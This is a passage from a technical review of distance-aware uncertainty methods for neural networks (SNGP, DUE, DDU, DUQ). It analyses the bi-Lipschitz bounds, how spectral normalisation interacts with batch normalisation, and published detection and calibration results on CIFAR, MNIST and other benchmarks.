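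An appendix by Smith and colleagues gives the lower bound as 1/(1 + L), which is wrong. If g(x) = −0.9x, then L = 0.9 and f(x) = 0.1x, so the block shrinks every distance to a tenth of its original size, but the formula gives a lower bound of about 0.53. The expression 1/(1 + L) is the correct lower bound for the inverse of f, which may be how the error arose, and a later proof in the same paper uses 1 − L. Liu and colleagues state the correct bounds but allow L = 1, where the lower bound is zero and a block with g(x) = −x maps every input to the same point.

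Even a correct bound becomes very weak in a deep network, because the factors multiply across blocks. With ten blocks and L = 0.9, the bound allows a distance to be multiplied by anything from 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613. For two CIFAR-10 images 80 units apart, it guarantees only that their features are at least 0.000000008 apart, a difference too small for any output layer to use. Real networks probably stay far from this limit, because every block would have to cancel nine-tenths of the remaining difference between the same two images, but the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

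A smaller L gives a stronger guarantee but makes the network less flexible. With L = 0.1, ten blocks multiply distances by a factor between 0.35 and 2.59, and each block can do little more than copy its input.

### SNGP, DUE and DDU

All three methods normalise a residual feature extractor, usually a Wide ResNet for images. They differ mainly in the output layer and in how they train it.

**SNGP** passes the feature vector h through 1,024 random cosine functions, cos(−wᵀh + b). It draws the weights w and offsets b at the start and never trains them. The logits are sums of the cosines weighted by β, which the network learns together with the feature extractor. The inner product of two feature vectors' cosine values approximates a Gaussian process kernel.

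In the last pass through the training data, SNGP also estimates how precisely the data determine β. With two classes, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ is

Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

where φ_i is the vector of cosine values for training image i, after scaling, p_i is its predicted probability, and τ is a small constant. The variance of the logit for a new input with cosine values φ is φᵀΣφ. It is small if similar images occurred in training. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 for an image with a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 for one with 0.99, so an ambiguous image reduces the variance about 25 times as much as a confidently classified one with the same features.

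SNGP then divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8), where v is this variance, and applies softmax. Suppose two classes have logits that differ by 4. With no variance, the leading class gets a probability of 0.98. With a variance of 20, the difference shrinks to 1.34 and the probability falls to 0.79.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SNGP's prediction approaches equal probabilities as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. One condition is a bi-Lipschitz feature extractor, which their image networks do not have. The proof also relies on a kernel that falls to zero with distance. SNGP only approximates such a kernel with a finite set of cosines, which left periodic ripples in the prediction in their one-dimensional test. Because the set is finite, SNGP also has a fixed number of output weights. Enough data can determine all of them precisely, which makes the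 variance small even in gaps between the data.

**DUE** uses inducing points, which are learned locations in feature space that stand in for the full training set. Van Amersfoort and colleagues place the initial points by clustering the features of a random sample of training images. Training adjusts the points, the kernel and the feature extractor together. Ten points were enough for CIFAR-10, and adding more did not significantly change accuracy. DUE applies the Gaussian process directly to the 640 features of its Wide ResNet. An older method, GPDNN, first compressed the features to 25 numbers, which made collapse more likely.

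The two groups disagree about which approximation behaves better away from the data. In the test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, DUE's predictions stayed uncertain in a gap in the data where SNGP's did not. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test and found that predictions from inducing points depended on where the points lay and did not return to the Gaussian process prior. They add that newer versions of the method may solve this. Both tests use one-dimensional inputs, so neither settles the question for images.

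**DDU** keeps the softmax layer and, after training, fits Gaussians to the features in a single pass through the training set. Mukhoti and colleagues found that a separate covariance matrix for each class detected unfamiliar inputs better than one shared matrix. DDU uses the softmax entropy only for inputs whose features have a high density under these Gaussians.

DDU also changes the blocks that reduce the size of the image. In a standard ResNet, the residual connection in such a block uses only one pixel from each 2 × 2 patch, so changes to the other three have no effect on it. DDU averages all four. It also uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. These changes make the features respond to more of the input, although averaging four pixels still discards most of the differences between them.

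### Convolutions

A convolution is also a linear map, so it has a spectral norm, but its matrix is far too large to write out. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has only 36,864 weights, yet on a 32 × 32 image it corresponds to a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix. Power iteration can avoid this matrix by applying the convolution in step 2 and its transpose in step 3. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) describes a method of this kind. It also discusses a faster method based on circulant matrices, which represent convolutions whose edges wrap around, but describes the resulting estimate as loose.

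A simpler shortcut reshapes the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and normalises that matrix, but the matrix's spectral norm can differ greatly from the convolution's. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with one channel and all nine weights equal to 1/9 becomes a row of nine numbers with a norm of 1/3. The convolution leaves a uniform image unchanged away from the edges, so on a large image its spectral norm is close to 1, about three times the estimate.

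DUE and DDU use the exact procedure for 1 × 1 convolutions and an approximation for larger ones, which van Amersfoort and colleagues say gives a lower bound on the true norm. A layer's norm can therefore exceed c after normalisation, so a nominal coefficient just below 1 may not make g a contraction (a function with a Lipschitz constant below 1). Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not precisely control the norm of a convolution, and suggest this as one reason why convolutions need a larger coefficient than fully connected layers.

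### Batch normalisation can undo the limit

Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale γ. When these statistics are fixed, its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |γ|/standard deviation over the channels. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ = 0.5 enlarges differences fivefold.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these constants in 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalisation. The values reached about 12 and exceeded 1 in 95% of the channels. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, so batch normalisation can enlarge distances well beyond what c implies.

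Batch normalisation can also cancel the effect of spectral normalisation. The function g in a Wide ResNet block contains two convolutions, and batch normalisation follows the first. If spectral normalisation halves the weights of that convolution, its outputs and their standard deviation also halve. Batch normalisation then divides by the smaller standard deviation, which undoes the halving, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The limit on the first convolution therefore has almost no effect on g. The limit on the second convolution does matter, because its output feeds directly into the sum x + g(x).

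DUE closes this gap by limiting batch normalisation too. It computes each batch normalisation layer's Lipschitz constant and reduces γ if the constant is too large. The whole network's Lipschitz constant then has a finite but loose upper bound. If g contains two convolutions and two batch normalisation layers, each with a limit of 3, its constant can still be as high as 3⁴ = 81.

Smith and colleagues tried to keep the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation strictly below 1, but found the networks difficult to train because the limit interferes with how batch normalisation works. For their experiments, they moved batch normalisation out of g and placed it between the blocks.

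### Two departures from the theory

The bounds for residual blocks require the input and output to have the same number of dimensions and g to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. Practical image classifiers meet neither condition.

Image networks use downsampling layers, which reduce the height and width of feature maps, to save computation and memory. Theorem 1 of Smith and colleagues, discussed earlier, shows that no map to fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. Van Amersfoort and colleagues identify these layers as the main gap in DUE's guarantee. The theory can still apply to the blocks between them.

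The coefficients are also too large. DUE and DDU use c = 3 on CIFAR-10, and SNGP uses c = 6 on CIFAR and ImageNet. With two convolutions per block and c = 6, g can have a Lipschitz constant of up to 36, even before accounting for batch normalisation. The lower bound 1 − L is then negative, so it guarantees nothing. A block could learn g(x) = −x and output zero for every input while staying within the limit.

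Liu and colleagues recommend trying values of c from 0.9 upwards and taking the smallest that preserves the original network's accuracy, and DUE uses a similar rule. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, lowering c from 3 to 0.9 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.8% to 94.5%. A high value may have no effect on many layers, because normalisation only changes layers whose norm exceeds c.

SNGP's network for classifying bacteria from DNA sequences departs even further from the theory. It is a small convolutional network with c = 10 and, as Liu and colleagues describe it, no residual connections. Normalisation still slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar bacteria. The lower bound for residual blocks cannot explain this improvement, so smoother features may be useful in themselves.

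### Preserving the coarse content of an image

Smith and colleagues looked for a weaker property that could still hold after downsampling. They describe an image as a sum of waves, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail.

A convolution that moves two pixels at a time gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by decimation, which keeps every second pixel in each direction. Decimation loses only some frequencies. It makes certain different frequencies indistinguishable, an effect called aliasing. In one dimension, for example, the signals 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1. A wave that changes slowly enough remains recognisable after decimation, and the Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives the exact limit. If a network halves the image size twice, its final feature map can represent frequencies up to a quarter of the original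 maximum, which in two dimensions is about a sixteenth of all the components of an image.

If residual blocks keep the low-frequency parts of two images apart, decimation will not bring them back together. Theorem 2 of Smith and colleagues states that they do. Let H be a filter that removes all frequencies above the cutoff. Then

(1 − L)‖H(x) − H(y)‖ ≤ ‖H(f(x)) − H(f(y))‖

The argument follows the difference x − y between two images through the layers of g. Convolutions multiply each frequency separately, so a convolution with a spectral norm below 1 shrinks the low-frequency part. Batch normalisation rescales whole channels and also keeps frequencies separate, but ReLU spreads each frequency over others because it multiplies the image by a mask of zeros and ones. The theorem therefore assumes that x − y has more content in the low-frequency band than in any other band of the same width.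 Spreading should then move more content out of the low band than into it. If so, g shrinks the low-frequency difference, and the residual connection preserves at least a fraction 1 − L of it, as in the derivation for whole images.

The proof has a gap because it replaces each frequency component with its size before combining them, which ignores possible cancellation. The following counterexample was derived for this report, not taken from the literature. Take two rows of three pixels, x = (5, 5, −5) and y = (4, 4, −4.6), and let g(x) = −0.8·ReLU(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8. The difference x − y is (1, 1, −0.4). Its lowest-frequency component is the sum of the pixels, 1.6, and the other two components have size 1.4, so the assumption holds. The residual block x + g(x) maps x to (1, 1, −5) and y to (0.8, 0.8, −4.6). Both outputs sum to −3, so their low-frequency difference is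 zero, although the theorem guarantees at least a fifth of the original. The outputs still differ, but only in the higher frequencies that decimation can lose.

The frequency explanation therefore depends on experiments. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with different coefficients and measured how often g shrank the low-frequency distance between two images, as the lower bound requires. The table shows this proportion for the first two blocks.

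| Coefficient c | Fashion-MNIST, block 1 | Fashion-MNIST, block 2 | MNIST, block 1 | MNIST, block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| No normalisation | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

No violations occurred with coefficients below 1, or in later blocks with any coefficient. Among coefficients above 1, smaller ones did not consistently reduce violations. Smith and colleagues call violations rare and the results consistent across datasets, which is too favourable a description of the first block on MNIST. Networks with large coefficients violated the condition more often early in training and mostly satisfied it by the end, which remains unexplained.

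The perfect results below 1 may be less informative than they look, because the paper gives two versions of the test, and any g with a Lipschitz constant below 1 automatically passes one of them. That version filters the images before applying g. The other applies g first and then the filter, as the theorem does.

On CIFAR-10, the test found no violations in any block, even without spectral normalisation. This supports the idea that residual networks tend to preserve coarse differences between ordinary images. But because unnormalised networks share this property, it cannot explain any advantage that normalised networks have on CIFAR-10.

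The assumption about low frequencies held for 86% of Fashion-MNIST inputs but for only 18% to 54% of the feature maps inside the networks. A search also found input changes that the theory was meant to exclude. With c = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, low-frequency changes of length 4.45 moved the features by only 0.63, while high-frequency changes of about the same length moved them by 0.90. The theory predicts that the low-frequency changes would move them more. When Smith and colleagues enforced the assumption by inserting filters after every block, the search could no longer find low-frequency changes that barely moved the features, but accuracy fell sharply.

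The evidence supports the claim that residual blocks usually preserve coarse differences between natural images. Mukhoti and colleagues cite this analysis for the broader view that spectral normalisation makes a network bi-Lipschitz, which it does not support for image classifiers with downsampling.

### How the two mechanisms differ

DUQ's gradient penalty and spectral normalisation both aim for features that are sensitive and smooth, but they constrain different parts of the network.

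| | DUQ's gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity under control | Gradient of the sum of the kernels | Largest singular value of each layer |
| Type of constraint | Soft: the classification loss can outweigh it | Hard upper limit, apart from errors in the estimate |
| Where it applies | At the training images | At every possible input |
| Source of sensitivity | Penalty on gradients below 1 | Residual connections |
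| Architecture | Any differentiable network | Residual blocks with equal input and output size |
| Main setting | Penalty weight λ | Coefficient c |

Spectral normalisation places a hard limit only on smoothness. Guaranteeing a minimum sensitivity requires a small Lipschitz constant in every residual block, and commonly used coefficients do not ensure this. So in practice, neither DUQ nor the residual methods guarantee that unfamiliar images keep distinct features. DUQ penalises insensitivity directly, but only in one direction at each training image. The residual methods rely on training not to cancel what the residual connection carries forward.

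Spectral normalisation also has a disadvantage, because it restricts a layer equally in all directions and at all inputs, including directions in which larger changes would help the classifier. A penalty applied only at the training images avoids this restriction elsewhere, but it also leaves the network unconstrained in the regions where unfamiliar inputs lie.

DUQ's CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, also has residual connections, which may account for some of its sensitivity. Comparing the Jacobian penalty and spectral normalisation on the same network, with and without residual connections, would separate the effect of the constraint from that of the connections.

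Van Amersfoort and colleagues preferred spectral normalisation to the penalty for DUE because they found it faster and more stable in training, and more effective against collapse. Three of them had also written the DUQ paper, which used the penalty. Liu and colleagues also saw unstable training with the penalty in deep residual networks, and found that it restricted the network too much on CIFAR-100. Both constraints need tuning, but c is easier to tune because accuracy on familiar data can guide the choice.

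Reversible networks offer a stronger guarantee than either. They use only invertible layers and avoid downsampling, so the whole feature extractor can be bi-Lipschitz. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that these networks use considerably more memory and can be difficult to train.

### Newer bi-Lipschitz architectures

*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) tries to make better use of a given pair of bounds with BiLipNet, a network with a chosen minimum sensitivity μ and maximum sensitivity ν. On two moons, the paper compared BiLipNet with an SNGP network of three residual blocks that had the same guaranteed range, μ = (1 − c)³ and ν = (1 + c)³. With c = 0.9, that range runs from 0.001 to 6.86. As the permitted range widened, BiLipNet's region of high confidence could follow the data very closely.

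Two networks with the same bounds may not be equally flexible. A residual network reaches its overall limits only if every block reaches its own limit in the same direction, so it may be unable to represent many functions that satisfy those overall limits. The network of Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, described earlier, also bounds the whole map directly instead of multiplying separate limits for each layer.

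For images, *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* keeps SNGP's overall design but replaces each of its three groups of four residual layers with a bi-Lipschitz component. This controls distances within each component, but the full classifier still maps images to fewer features, so Theorem 1 applies to it too.

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* tested different values for both limits of its penalty, training on CIFAR-10 and using CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data. Very tight limits worsened the network's uncertainty estimates and made it less able to fit complex relationships. Results also depended on the penalty's weight and were best at around 0.5. The paper leaves choosing this weight automatically to future work.

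### Transformers

Transformers also contain residual connections, and Liu and colleagues present SNGP as suitable for them, but their language experiment barely tests this. They fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained transformer, to recognise what chatbot users wanted, and applied spectral normalisation (c = 0.95) only to the pooler, a single fully connected layer after the transformer blocks. They did not normalise the blocks because they thought BERT's pre-trained features already preserved distances well enough and that further constraints might reduce accuracy. The pooler has no residual connection, so normalising it can limit only how much it enlarges differences between inputs.

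Extending the method to transformer blocks would take more than limiting their weight matrices. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words, multiplies input vectors by one another, so its sensitivity depends on the size of the inputs as well as on the weights. Suppose three words are represented by the numbers q, a and −a, and all the weight matrices equal 1. Attention replaces q with an average of the three numbers, weighted by the softmax of q times each number. At q = 0, the derivative of this average with respect to q is (1 + 2a²)/3, which rises from 1 at a = 1 to 67 at a = 10 with the same weight matrices. Transformers normally rescale their vectors before attention, which limits a in practice, but a coefficient below 1 on the weights does not by itself keep an attention block within the bounds for f(x) = x + g(x).

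## What the experiments show about each method

Without a guarantee, the case for the gradient penalty and for spectral normalisation depends on experiments. The most useful ones train the same network with and without the constraint and compare the results.

### DUQ on two moons

In the DUQ paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 20 units on 1,000 points from the two moons dataset. Only the version with the two-sided penalty was uncertain everywhere away from the data. The penalty weight had little effect on classification, so the differences in uncertainty did not show up in accuracy.

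The kernel's length scale also had to be between 0.05 and 0.5 to give good uncertainty estimates, although accuracy did not depend on it. A network of reversible layers, which cannot map two inputs to the same features, also gave good uncertainty estimates with DUQ's kernel output. This suggests that the penalty helps on two moons because it keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. On larger image datasets, however, van Amersfoort and colleagues could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from reversible networks.

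The two moons results are pictures without a numerical score. The colours are rescaled within each figure, so they show where a network's confidence is higher or lower, but not by how much.

### A small gain on Fashion-MNIST

For Fashion-MNIST, DUQ used a network with three convolutional layers and no residual connections. The table gives averages over five training runs for each penalty weight λ. The AUROC columns show how well the network's uncertainty separated Fashion-MNIST from letters (NotMNIST) and from handwritten digits (MNIST).

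| λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The best weight raised the AUROC for MNIST by only 0.007, about twice the standard error of the difference (its typical random error). A weight of 0.5 lowered it by 0.016, more than three times the standard error. The evidence that a large weight lowers the AUROC is therefore stronger than the evidence that a small one raises it.

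The penalty weight that van Amersfoort and colleagues chose on NotMNIST, 0.05, was also the best for MNIST. But 0.5 tied with it on NotMNIST and gave the worst result of all on MNIST, so choosing by NotMNIST could just as easily have led to a network that was worse at detecting digits than one without the penalty.

Most of DUQ's advantage on this dataset comes from its output layer. The same network with a softmax output had an AUROC of 0.843 for MNIST. Replacing softmax with kernels raised it to 0.948, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.955, so the kernels account for 0.105 of the total gain of 0.112. An ensemble of five softmax networks reached 0.861.

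### A larger gain on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the penalty made a much bigger difference. With a weight of 0.5, it raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, so the network made about a sixth more mistakes.

An ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 0.906 and an accuracy of 94.1%. Without the penalty, the kernel output was worse than softmax at detecting house numbers, the opposite of the result on Fashion-MNIST. The penalty raised the kernel output's AUROC by 0.066, but the first 0.045 of that only brought it level with softmax. This fits the view that training pulls the images of each class towards their centroid and pulls unfamiliar images along with them.

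Ensembles did about as well as DUQ. An ensemble of three softmax networks reached 0.926, one of five reached 0.933 and one of fifteen reached 0.942. The ensemble of five also had higher accuracy, at 95.2%.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also plotted each image's largest kernel value. Most CIFAR-10 images had values very close to 1, while the values for SVHN images were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. That spread implies that about a tenth of the SVHN images had values above 0.9 and so were close to a centroid, although they concluded that unfamiliar images end up away from all the centroids.

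A second test was closer to practical use. It mixed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with about 26,000 from SVHN, rejected the images with the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. Every prediction on an SVHN image counted as wrong, so even a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier would score about 28% if it rejected none. DUQ and the ensemble of five performed similarly. In the same test with Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, DUQ did better than the ensemble, even though the ensemble was more accurate on Fashion-MNIST alone.

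### Several methods on one Wide ResNet

In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same Wide ResNet as the feature extractor. They again used SVHN for the unfamiliar images. The table shows averages over five runs, with standard errors for the AUROC.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.967 ± 0.005 |
| Softmax | 96.2% | 0.932 ± 0.008 |
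| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 ± 0.006 |
| SV-DKL with DUE's feature extractor | 95.7% | 0.959 ± 0.001 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 ± 0.005 |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 ± 0.003 |

DUQ and SNGP were each 0.008 ahead of softmax, which is no more than the standard error of the difference. DUE's lead of 0.026 is nearly three times its standard error. DUQ made about a third more classification mistakes than softmax. DUQ's lead was 0.021 on the smaller ResNet-18, so it seems to help less when the network is stronger.

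Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute DUE's advantage over SNGP to its inducing points. SV-DKL's results support this explanation, since it also uses inducing points and did as well as DUE with the same feature extractor. But DUE also limits batch normalisation in its feature extractor, while SNGP does not, so the inducing points may not explain the whole difference.

The results also depend on who trains the networks. Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data and reported an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP, slightly above DUE's 0.958. Their softmax network also scored higher, at 0.946 compared with 0.932 in the DUE paper. This difference between two softmax networks is larger than DUQ's or SNGP's lead over softmax in that paper, so comparing results across papers can easily put the methods in the wrong order.

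DUE also works for regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on about 750 records from the Infant Health and Development Program, where the task is to predict how much a treatment would help each individual. DUE's typical error on the remaining cases fell from 0.91 when a random tenth were referred to an expert to 0.48 when the most uncertain tenth were referred. For an ensemble of five networks, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.76. DUE's uncertainty was more useful than the ensemble's for choosing which cases to refer, but the experiment didn't include a version of DUE without spectral normalisation, so the constraint may not be the reason.

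### Turning spectral normalisation on and off

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately by training each network with and without spectral normalisation, and with either a softmax or a Gaussian process (GP) output. The table shows the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs in four tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Softmax | Softmax, normalised | GP | GP, normalised (SNGP) |
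|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On CIFAR-10, the GP improved detection but spectral normalisation did not. On CIFAR-100, normalising the GP network raised its AUROC by 0.011, which is less than the spread of about 0.02 between runs. The results were similar on the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the GP raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.902, and adding normalisation left it at 0.902.

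SV-DKL's AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 after a change of architecture and the addition of a constraint. Liu and colleagues' Wide ResNet with a GP output reached 0.964 without a constraint. Their GP uses a different approximation, but the result suggests that most of SV-DKL's improvement came from the architecture.

One possible reason for the small effect on images is that SNGP's coefficient of 6 is too loose to change the network much. Another is that residual networks may already preserve enough of the differences between images, as Smith and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest.

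Spectral normalisation helped more in the other two tasks. In the chatbot task, a BERT model learned to recognise 150 kinds of request and then had to detect requests of other kinds. Normalisation raised the AUROC by 0.025 with a softmax output and by 0.028 with a GP output. In the DNA task, the network learned ten classes of bacteria and had to detect 60 classes that biologists discovered later. Normalisation raised the AUROC by 0.018 with either output, but even the best AUROC was only 0.672. At that level, if one familiar and one unfamiliar sequence are picked at random, the familiar one gets the higher uncertainty about a third of the time.

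The gains are clearest in networks whose normalised layers have no residual connections, so smoother features are a more likely explanation than preserved distances. With a softmax output, normalisation also raised the DNA network's accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6%.

### Calibration and data augmentation

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the GP reduced the ECE from 0.107 to 0.034, while normalising the softmax network left it almost unchanged at 0.111. Using both gave an ECE of 0.030.

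Liu and colleagues found a more mixed effect on ImageNet. Spectral normalisation raised the ECE of a softmax network from 0.032 to 0.079 on ordinary images but lowered it from 0.103 to 0.074 on corrupted ones. In a network with a GP, it lowered the ECE slightly, from 0.017 to 0.013 on ordinary images and from 0.049 to 0.045 on corrupted ones. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 76.0% and 76.4% in all four networks. They did not report how well these networks detected unfamiliar images.

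On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, data augmentation improved detection more than spectral normalisation did. Liu and colleagues used AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered versions of each image. AugMix raised the unnormalised GP network's AUROC for SVHN from 0.964 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.855 on CIFAR-100. Combining AugMix with normalisation gave 0.976 on CIFAR-10 and 0.870 on CIFAR-100.

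Ensembles also benefited mainly from the GP. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten softmax networks reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.970 for ten GP networks and 0.967 for ten SNGP networks. On CIFAR-100, the results were 0.812, 0.828 and 0.838, so normalisation again helped a little on the harder dataset.

### A direct comparison of the two constraints

Most comparisons of DUQ with SNGP, DUE or DDU change both the output layer and the constraint. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training DUQ-GP, a variant that combines a gradient penalty with SNGP's Gaussian process. The following table compares networks with the same Wide ResNet and type of output layer. The AUROC is for detecting SVHN.

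| Constraint | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.017 | 0.964 | 80.3% | 0.034 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation (SNGP) | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.960 | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.846 |
| Gradient penalty (DUQ-GP) | 95.8% | 0.027 | 0.939 | 79.7% | 0.112 | 0.777 |

The gradient penalty made detection worse on both datasets, by more than twice the spread between runs. This is the best evidence in these papers for choosing spectral normalisation over the gradient penalty in a network with a Gaussian process output. The unconstrained network did about as well as SNGP, so the results don't show that either constraint is needed.

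The result may not apply to DUQ itself. DUQ-GP has no centroids, so its penalty cannot act on the sum of DUQ's kernels. Also, DUQ's kernel output on CIFAR-10 was worse than softmax without the penalty, which left a specific problem for the penalty to correct. The Gaussian process on the Wide ResNet did not have this problem.

DUQ-GP's figures are also close to those of an ordinary softmax network, which had an ECE of 0.028 on CIFAR-10 and 0.107 on CIFAR-100, so the Gaussian process may have been contributing little. Perhaps the penalty brought features so close together, relative to the kernel's length scale, that the variance was small everywhere. The Gaussian process would then have left the logits almost unchanged before softmax. If so, a different length scale might recover much of the lost performance.

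The uncertainty score matters about as much as the constraint. Liu and colleagues computed the image AUROCs in their comparison from the largest softmax probability. They found that the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the overall size of the logits, generally detected unfamiliar images better, with an AUROC of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In the DUE paper, DUQ used its largest kernel value while the other methods used entropy, so part of the difference between DUQ and the others may come from the score.

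### Recognising mistakes on corrupted images

A useful measure of uncertainty should also rise when a familiar kind of image becomes harder to classify. Postels and colleagues tested this on CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. They also tested segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. For this they used corrupted photographs of city streets from the Cityscapes dataset, and scenes from the driving simulator CARLA in which the sun gradually set or the rain grew heavier.

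Postels and colleagues measured how well uncertainty separated wrong predictions from correct ones, because several of the methods do not produce probabilities and the ECE requires them. The table gives the AUROC for this task, averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
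| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |

SNGP was better than softmax in three of the four tests and slightly worse on CARLA, although Postels and colleagues write that it "consistently" outperformed softmax. It was worse than the ensemble in all four.

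They also introduced a second measure, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). It ranks predictions from most to least certain, measures the accuracy of the predictions above each possible cut-off, and compares the result with a random ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. For example, if a model gets one of four predictions wrong, the rAULC is 1 when the wrong prediction is the most uncertain and 0.56 when it is the second most uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 0.833, SNGP 0.766, softmax 0.708, DUQ 0.614 and DDU 0.441.

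DDU did poorly partly because Postels and colleagues tested only its density score. Many mistakes on blurred images come from ambiguity, which DDU measures separately with softmax entropy. Still, the density ranked mistakes worse than chance on CARLA, so it is a poor choice for anyone who wants a single score for predicting errors.

The CIFAR-10 networks in this study were also less accurate than those in the other papers. The softmax network classified 88.2% of the uncorrupted test images correctly, compared with 94% to 96% elsewhere, so the methods might rank differently with more accurate networks.

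### DUQ without its penalty

Postels and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the lowest loss on validation images from the familiar classes. For DUQ, the best penalty weight by this criterion was zero on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their DUQ results on CIFAR-10 therefore appear to come from a network with kernels and no gradient penalty.

A weight of zero is not surprising, because the validation images were all familiar and the penalty tends to make classification slightly worse. It shows that the penalty did not help with familiar data, but the penalty could still help with unfamiliar data. For detecting SVHN, Postels and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.843 for DUQ, close to the 0.861 in the DUQ paper without the penalty and well below the 0.927 with the penalty.

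DUQ's failure on CIFAR-100 probably has little to do with its gradient penalty. Postels and colleagues attribute the failure to the centroids, which become noisy when there are many classes and few images of each. With 100 classes, a batch of 128 images contains an average of 1.3 images per class, and more than a quarter of the classes are missing from a typical batch. DUQ-GP, which has a gradient penalty but no centroids, trained successfully on CIFAR-100, which supports this explanation.

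### Detection results from the same study

Postels and colleagues also measured how well the methods detected unfamiliar datasets after training on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.937, SNGP 0.925, dropout 0.885 and DDU 0.663. On CIFAR-100, SNGP was the best of these at 0.861, followed by dropout at 0.820, DUQ at 0.766, the ensemble at 0.758 and DDU at 0.638.

A third dataset, STL-10, is a questionable test because nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10. A classifier that confidently recognises a ship in a photograph from a new source has not necessarily made a mistake. The ensemble scored 0.875 on this test and SNGP scored 0.726.

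The ranking changed when the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, so a single pair of datasets is not enough to rank these methods. After this training, DDU was better than SNGP at detecting both CIFAR-10 images (0.764 vs. 0.686) and SVHN images (0.809 vs. 0.795). The difference on SVHN means little, though, because SNGP's result had a standard deviation of 0.112 over five runs.

### Does a stronger constraint help?

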